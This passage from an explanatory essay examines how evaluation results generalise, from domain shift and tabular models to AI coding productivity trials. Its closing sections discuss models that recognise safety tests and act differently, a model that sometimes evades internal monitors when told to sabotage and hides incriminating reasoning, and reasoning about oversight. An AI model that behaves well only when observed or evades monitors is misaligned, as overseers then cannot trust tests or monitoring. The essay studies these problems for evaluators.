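Developers can also collect training data from more places, so that fewer cases in the target are unfamiliar. In trial terminology, this improves overlap. Broader data can also expose a shortcut by including places where the shortcut fails.

The coloured digits show how effective this can be. In the scores that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reproduce, ordinary training classified only 10.0% of the reversed-colour images correctly when the training data contained none. When the training data included the reversed-colour domain and one of the other domains was held out for testing, ordinary training scored 71.7% or 72.9%, close to the 75% that shape allows. In these two cases, colour matches the label for 80% or 90% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other, so it barely predicts the label in the pooled data.

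The extra data must change how often colour matches the label, so another domain where it matched 85% of the time would have made no difference. Adding data also works here because nothing in the image identifies its domain. X-rays do contain signs of which hospital they came from, so pooling hospitals can add a shortcut instead of removing one, as it did with pneumonia.

Some of the clearest recent evidence about variety in training data comes from models that use some labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of other rows, without further training. Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*, trained 88 of these models, each on one table, and tested them on 107 others. A model trained only on a table of American colleges did about as well as a random forest, a standard method that is trained separately on each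 new table. Developers had generally assumed that such a model needs to learn from a huge and varied collection of tables.

The number of different tasks mattered most. Each task in this kind of training consists of predicting one column from some of the others. When Ma and colleagues allowed only five tasks, the models did barely better than guessing on new tables. With tens of thousands of tasks from the same rows and columns, they did well. Training on the table of colleges, which has 7,063 rows and 45 columns, gave an average AUROC of 0.916 on the new classification tables. Training on a table of poker hands with more than a million rows but only 11 columns gave 0.706.

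Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, extended the work to a collection of 1,732 tables. Training on only the 607 tables with at least 30 columns produced a worse model, although such tables had been the most useful when used alone. The narrower tables apparently contributed kinds of task that the wide ones lacked. Removing duplicate tables made no difference. In the single-table experiments, training on a table from the same field as the new one gave no particular advantage.

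A table of colleges contains nothing resembling house prices in California, so it is hard to explain these results by familiarity with similar cases from broad training. Shaheen and colleagues think the models learn a general procedure for finding the labelled rows most relevant to a new case and combining their outcomes. If so, the models get the relation between inputs and outcome from the new table's labelled rows. A hospital could use such a model with a modest number of its own labelled patients. These experiments don't show that the model would work at a hospital with no labelled patients, or keep working if the relation changed after a hospital had labelled its patients.

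### Representation transplants

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method starts from a trained network and prepares it for targets that could plausibly differ from the training data. They explain it with a panel of people answering moral questions, such as whether a scientist should test a risky drug on a volunteer. The answer depends partly on a hidden factor, the person's moral outlook. The chance of a "yes" to a given question is

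P(yes | question) = Σ P(outlook | question) × P(yes | question, outlook),

summing over outlooks. The method assumes that the first factor, which describes who answers the question, can change between panels. The second, which describes how such a person would answer, stays the same.

The training data show only the overall share of "yes" answers. Suppose half the people who answered were mainly concerned with outcomes, and 55% of all answers were "yes". That total is consistent with 90% of the outcome-minded people and 20% of the others saying yes, but also with 70% and 40%. In a new panel where 80% are outcome-minded, the first pair of rates gives 76% "yes" answers and the second gives 64%. The training data therefore don't determine a single prediction for the new panel, though they do rule out many.

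A network turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. A transplant changes the part of this list that carries information about the hidden factor and leaves alone the part that determines the answer once that factor is known. The program applies different transplants to the training data to generate imaginary target domains consistent with that data. It searches for a domain on which the current classifier does badly, then retrains the classifier to reduce its largest error over all the imaginary domains found so far. It repeats these two steps until the largest error settles.

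The method scored 76.0% on the reversed colours, while every earlier method in the comparison scored about 10% under the same rule for choosing settings. Even so, the method may not have learned to ignore colour. A model that used only shape would be right at most 75% of the time and would do about equally well in every domain. Many versions of the classifier saved during training misclassified about 35% to 42% of images in the training domains but only 22% to 30% in the target. They had probably learned to rely slightly on colour in the opposite direction, which helps in this target. Testing on images with random colours would show how much of the score depends on this reliance on colour.

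The results on realistic images were less dramatic. On PACS, the method scored 84.6%, slightly below ordinary training at 85.5%. On OfficeHome, it scored 69.3%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training and 68.7% for CORAL. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that PACS violates their main assumption, because turning a photograph into a sketch can change which object its outline resembles. Some of the gain on OfficeHome may come from the starting network, since they took the other methods' scores from the earlier DomainBed results rather than rerunning them.

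The method provably achieves the smallest possible worst-case error over the targets assumed to be plausible, given unlimited training data and perfect optimisation. The proof also requires a form of overlap: every transplanted case must correspond to one that could occur in the domain it is moved to. The program can encourage this between training domains, but nobody can check that it holds in the target without data from there.

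## From AI test results to performance in use

An evaluation of a general-purpose AI system has the same parts as a trial. The sample is the test questions or the participants, the treatment is a model with its instructions, tools and settings, and the target is the work planned for the system. Results can fail to carry over to that work because of any of the four kinds of difference between RALES and Ontario.

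When a test involves only the model, the first kind of difference, in people, becomes a difference in cases. For example, a legal test may supply the relevant documents with each question, while a lawyer's request does not. The setting differs when a test stops an agent at a time limit that a user would not impose, or when someone in an office checks the model's work and the test has no such check.

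The treatment can differ even when the model is the same. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the organisation that runs the test reported that OpenAI's model Astra scored 63% with one piece of connecting software and 99% with another. A buyer who gets the model without the second piece therefore has a different system from the one that scored 99%.

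Outcome measures also differ between tests and use. SWE-Bench gives models programming problems from real projects and checks their solutions automatically. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass these checks.

A score can also be wrong even for the test that produced it. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited 4,320 runs of τ-bench, in which AI agents handle customers' requests by changing a database. The scoring code worked out the correct final state of the database and, in doing so, overwrote the agent's version with it. The benchmark's own software had already saved what it needed, but Chen's software read the database after the overwrite and so marked many failures as successes. Correcting this lowered the success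 rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first.

Readers often can't check for such problems. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on Astra did not give the number of questions in one of its internal tests. Without that number, readers can't calculate the margin of error.

### Two sound results that do not join

A claim that an AI system will be useful usually rests on a chain of inferences, for example from test scores to the quality of drafts, and from drafts to finished work. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that there can be good evidence for each inference but none for the chain. Two inferences join only if the conclusion of the first is the starting point of the second. At each join, Reynolds suggests checking the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

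Legal research provides a real case. Some vendors sold tools that search a database of legal sources before answering, and advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements. One promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found no published evidence for these claims. When they tested the tools, those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The vendors had reasoned from the quality of the database to the quality of the answers, but a tool can search a reliable database and still miss the relevant case or misreport it. (Newer versions may do better.)

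Reynolds also gives an invented case in which both studies are sound but together do not show that the reviewed memos will be reliable. In one, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the documents. In the other, lawyers who review drafts from a research tool catch 99% of the made-up citations. Suppose the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. One memo in five would then be defective, and neither study would have detected this, because the first did not require any searching and the second counted only made-up citations.

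Inferences can also fail to combine when all five items match. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one study finds that systems with higher test scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of the defects in the same drafts:

| | Defective drafts per 100 | Share caught in review | Defects left | Prediction from the 90% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring system | 10 | 70% | 3 | 1 |
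| Lower-scoring system | 40 | 95% | 2 | 4 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, so the average catch rate is right. But the higher-scoring system mostly omits cases, which are hard to notice, while the other mostly invents citations, which are easy to check. The higher-scoring system therefore leaves more defects in the finished work, even though its drafts are better.

The correct calculation is

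P(final | score) = Σ P(final | draft, score) × P(draft | score), summing over draft outcomes.

The second study gives only P(final | draft). An analyst can use that in place of P(final | draft, score) if the score doesn't help predict the final result once the draft outcome is known. This assumption failed in the two-study blood pressure example when the drug had a direct effect on strokes.

One could object that "defective draft" was too coarse an outcome, and that recording the type of defect would have exposed the mismatch. Reynolds agrees and treats recording the type as a way to fix the problem, but somebody still has to suspect that the type matters, which takes knowledge of legal work. Reynolds also concedes that existing theories of test validity can accommodate these points. The argument is useful mainly because different organisations do the studies. A developer tests the model,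 a law firm tests its review procedure, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the two results can be combined.

A published average can also omit details that the next study needs. Reynolds describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions and made 32 comparisons of scores with and without it. The median change in a model's average score was under one percentage point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven points, some up and some down. A firm whose requests resemble the questions on which scores fell could not detect that drop from the average. It would need the results for each question to reweight the test to match its own work.

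The firm can avoid the chain by testing the finished product on its own cases. In Reynolds's illustration, a Canadian employment-law group will accept defects in at most 3% of memos after review, and tests a tool on two kinds of request, using 200 past requests of each kind. With one defective memo in 200, the upper 95% confidence limit is 2.35%, which is below the 3% maximum, so the evidence supports using the tool for that kind of request. With 18 in 200, the lower limit is 5.9%, which is above the maximum, so the evidence doesn't support using it. Two in 200 would give an upper limit of 3.11%, which would be inconclusive.

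After this test, the firm does not need the developer's score to make its decision. But the test does not confirm that the score predicts anything, because the firm tried only one system. It also does not show what the score measures. Correct answers to questions that come with documents are consistent with both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at questions that come with documents", just as the emeralds in Goodman's example are consistent with both "green" and "grue".

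### Trials of AI help for programmers

Researchers have studied AI's effect on programming more thoroughly than its effect on most other work, and their results look contradictory. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

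*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Programmers given an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

Both results can be right because the studies differ in several ways. The METR programmers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, while the company programmers had a tool that suggests code completions. METR measured how long programmers took on tasks they had defined before random assignment. The other experiments counted completed tasks, and Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise because people split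 their work into smaller pieces.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of their study as possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, so the researchers warned against applying the result to other programmers or to later models.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). The results for the returning programmers come closest to a comparison in which only the tools changed. But pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and the intervals from the two trials overlap.

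METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement because some programmers and tasks were missing from it. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. People were therefore leaving out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

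This is a failure of overlap, and a larger trial of the same kind would not fix it. If nobody will do a certain kind of task without AI, the trial has no comparison for it, and reweighting cannot supply one. An analyst can only assume an effect for the missing tasks and see how the answer changes, as *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* does.

With assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, this 2026 reanalysis raises the estimated speedup from 6% for the whole sample to about 20%.

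### Code activity and finished software

Records of ordinary work cover far more people than a trial can. In its May introduction to a survey of AI users, METR (2026) describes such evidence as very large in scale and fairly cheap, but prone to selection effects because people choose whether and how much to use AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), rose from 21.2 per active programmer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

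Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits on use.

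Staff do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But reviewing became a bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise. That is reassuring, but this measure would miss code that works but is hard to maintain. Other firms may have had more trouble. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a software vendor's data on 22,000 programmers, in which review times, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than individual output.

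The age of the code may explain part of the contrast with METR's first trial. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller increase was not statistically significant. METR's programmers worked on large, mature projects. Age is therefore a plausible effect modifier, although the newer codebases also used more modern technology.

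In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied AI coding tools at several stages, from writing code to people using new apps. They compared more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar programmers from a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI tools made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. They also worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, which are packaged, installable versions of software. In four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

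| | Programmers | AI tools | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 at three companies | Code completion | Completed tasks | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 on mature open-source projects | Mainly Cursor, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer |
| METR | 57 on more varied open-source projects | Tools of late 2025 | Time per task | 18% shorter (returning), 4% shorter (new) |
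| He and colleagues | 802 at one company | Cursor and Claude Code | Pull requests | 46% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 on GitHub | Completion and two kinds of agent | Commits; releases | 180% more; 30% more |

Only the last row compares two outcomes for the same people and tools, so it is the best evidence that the choice of outcome matters. Someone who assumed that releases would rise by the same proportion as commits would have predicted more than twice the actual number of releases.

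Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With a single stage and equal weight on the two inputs (a simplification), this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If both inputs start at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

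Bottlenecks may be only part of the explanation. AI can also write longer code to do the same job, which would inflate the early measures even if no later stage held work back. One category of agent raised lines of code by 741% but pull requests by only 65%.

In both explanations, activity is a poor surrogate for output because AI changes the relation between them. Before AI, a programmer who wrote twice as much code had probably done more useful work, just as irregular heartbeats predicted death before doctors began suppressing them with drugs. The same caution applies to worldwide totals. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that public coding grew in 99% of 184 economies, but notes that this does not show how much more usable software people produced.

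Releases are also an imperfect measure. They are weak evidence of quality, and the GitHub and marketplace data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

### Guidelines for trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials in which researchers randomly give some people access to AI. The guidelines rest on five principles: the outcome should measure the ability of interest, the design should isolate the effect of AI, researchers should state where the result applies, the statistics should support the conclusion, and other people should be able to check the work.

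Some of the threats it lists are specific to AI, such as people in the control group using AI without permission or a developer updating the model halfway through. The guidelines recommend checking who uses AI and keeping the same model version throughout. They also recommend treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and tools rather than about AI in general.

The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. METR's first trial would apparently not meet it, because the confidence interval for its 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

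Fixing the model version makes a trial easier to interpret but does not keep the result current. METR's first trial used tools from February to June 2025. By February 2026, the company in He and colleagues' study had access to three newer generations of models. A year-long trial may produce a precise result about a system that few people still use.

### Correcting unrepresentative ratings

In many evaluations, people rate a system's answers, for instance as helpful or unsafe. The raters are often paid online workers, who tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, while a health chatbot's users may be mostly older. Some raters also drop out, perhaps because the material is upsetting. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) corrects for both problems with a doubly robust estimator, like the one used for trials.

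Suppose developers ask 800 younger and 200 older people to rate a chatbot, but 70% of its users will be older. All the younger people finish, and 90% of them rate it "helpful". Half the older people finish, and 60% of those who do rate it "helpful". Overall, 87% of the ratings are "helpful", but weighting each group by its share of users gives the correct figure, 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%.

The weight for each completed rating is the importance weight divided by the chance of finishing. It is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a younger rater and (0.7/0.2)/0.5 = 7 for an older one. The weighted average is

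(800 × 0.375 × 90 + 100 × 7 × 60) / 1,000 = 69%.

The researchers add a new element, artificial ratings, by asking a language model to rate each answer as a person of a given age, education and so on would. They use these ratings and the real characteristics to help predict human ratings. Errors in the artificial ratings do not bias the estimate as long as the weights are right.

In tests on simulated and partly simulated data, the method's confidence intervals remained reliable under stronger sampling bias than those of existing methods. The method is limited by the usual assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same answer equally in both groups. For example, a patient worried about a symptom may judge a chatbot's reply differently from a paid rater of the same age.

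### Models that recognise a test

A safety test can change a model's behaviour if the model recognises it as a test, much as the check-ups and attention in a trial can change people's behaviour. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they detect it mainly in the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of test scenarios that gave its model Haiku 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations, because the model had often identified the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

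The problem has continued in newer models. Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, released in 2026, and said this awareness was "not always verbalized". It also reported significantly more written signs of awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, while its later model, Astra, never did. But Astra also showed much more awareness of being evaluated than Sol, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

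A comparison of two models can still be valid despite a testing effect if the effect is the same for both, as with the trial engagement effects that Ung and colleagues studied. That assumption is hard to defend when one model recognises tests more often. Suppose two models each break the rules in 40% of hard tasks, but never when they recognise a test. The old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one 90%, so their test scores will be 36% and 4%, although they are equally unsafe in use. Nothing published shows that this happened with Astra, which may really be much safer, but we cannot rule it out from the scores alone.

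Reweighting can't repair the problem because it changes only how much each test case counts. If a model behaves well in every test because it recognises each one as a test, every weighted average of the results will show perfect behaviour. The relation between input and behaviour changes between testing and use, and reweighting adjusts only the mix of inputs.

An analyst could instead keep only the tests that the model did not recognise as tests. That requires knowing which ones they were, and the model's written reasoning does not always show that it recognised a test. The tests that are kept may also be unrepresentative, for example because they are more mundane than those removed.

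More realistic tests should help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often in Astra as in Sol. These tasks are closer to real work than invented scenarios are, but they come from one company, and Astra might still distinguish a simulation from real use. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

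### What field monitoring adds

Unlike testing, monitoring a model after release provides observations from the target setting, so it does not require assuming that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. OpenAI now monitors for misbehaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools.

Logs of what agents did can show more than whether they passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading them, and describe agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Incidents can also change a developer's overall judgement of risk. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

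What monitoring can establish about the failure rate depends on the share of failures it catches. If a perfect monitor detected no failures in 54,000 independent tasks, the true failure rate would probably be below about 1 in 18,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). If the monitor caught only half of all failures, the limit would be about 1 in 9,000. The share it catches is hard to measure, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

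A model may also behave differently because it expects monitoring. OpenAI studies this together with evaluation awareness as "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task. If the monitoring is permanent, good behaviour that depends on it still counts in the target setting, but the result would not carry over to a customer who runs the model without a monitor.

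Monitoring also detects a failure only once it has begun, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. A gradual release limits the damage while evidence accumulates, and OpenAI at first restricted Astra's use even among its own staff. But early users are another unrepresentative sample. Programmers at an AI company may rarely give a model the kinds of task or access that the public will.
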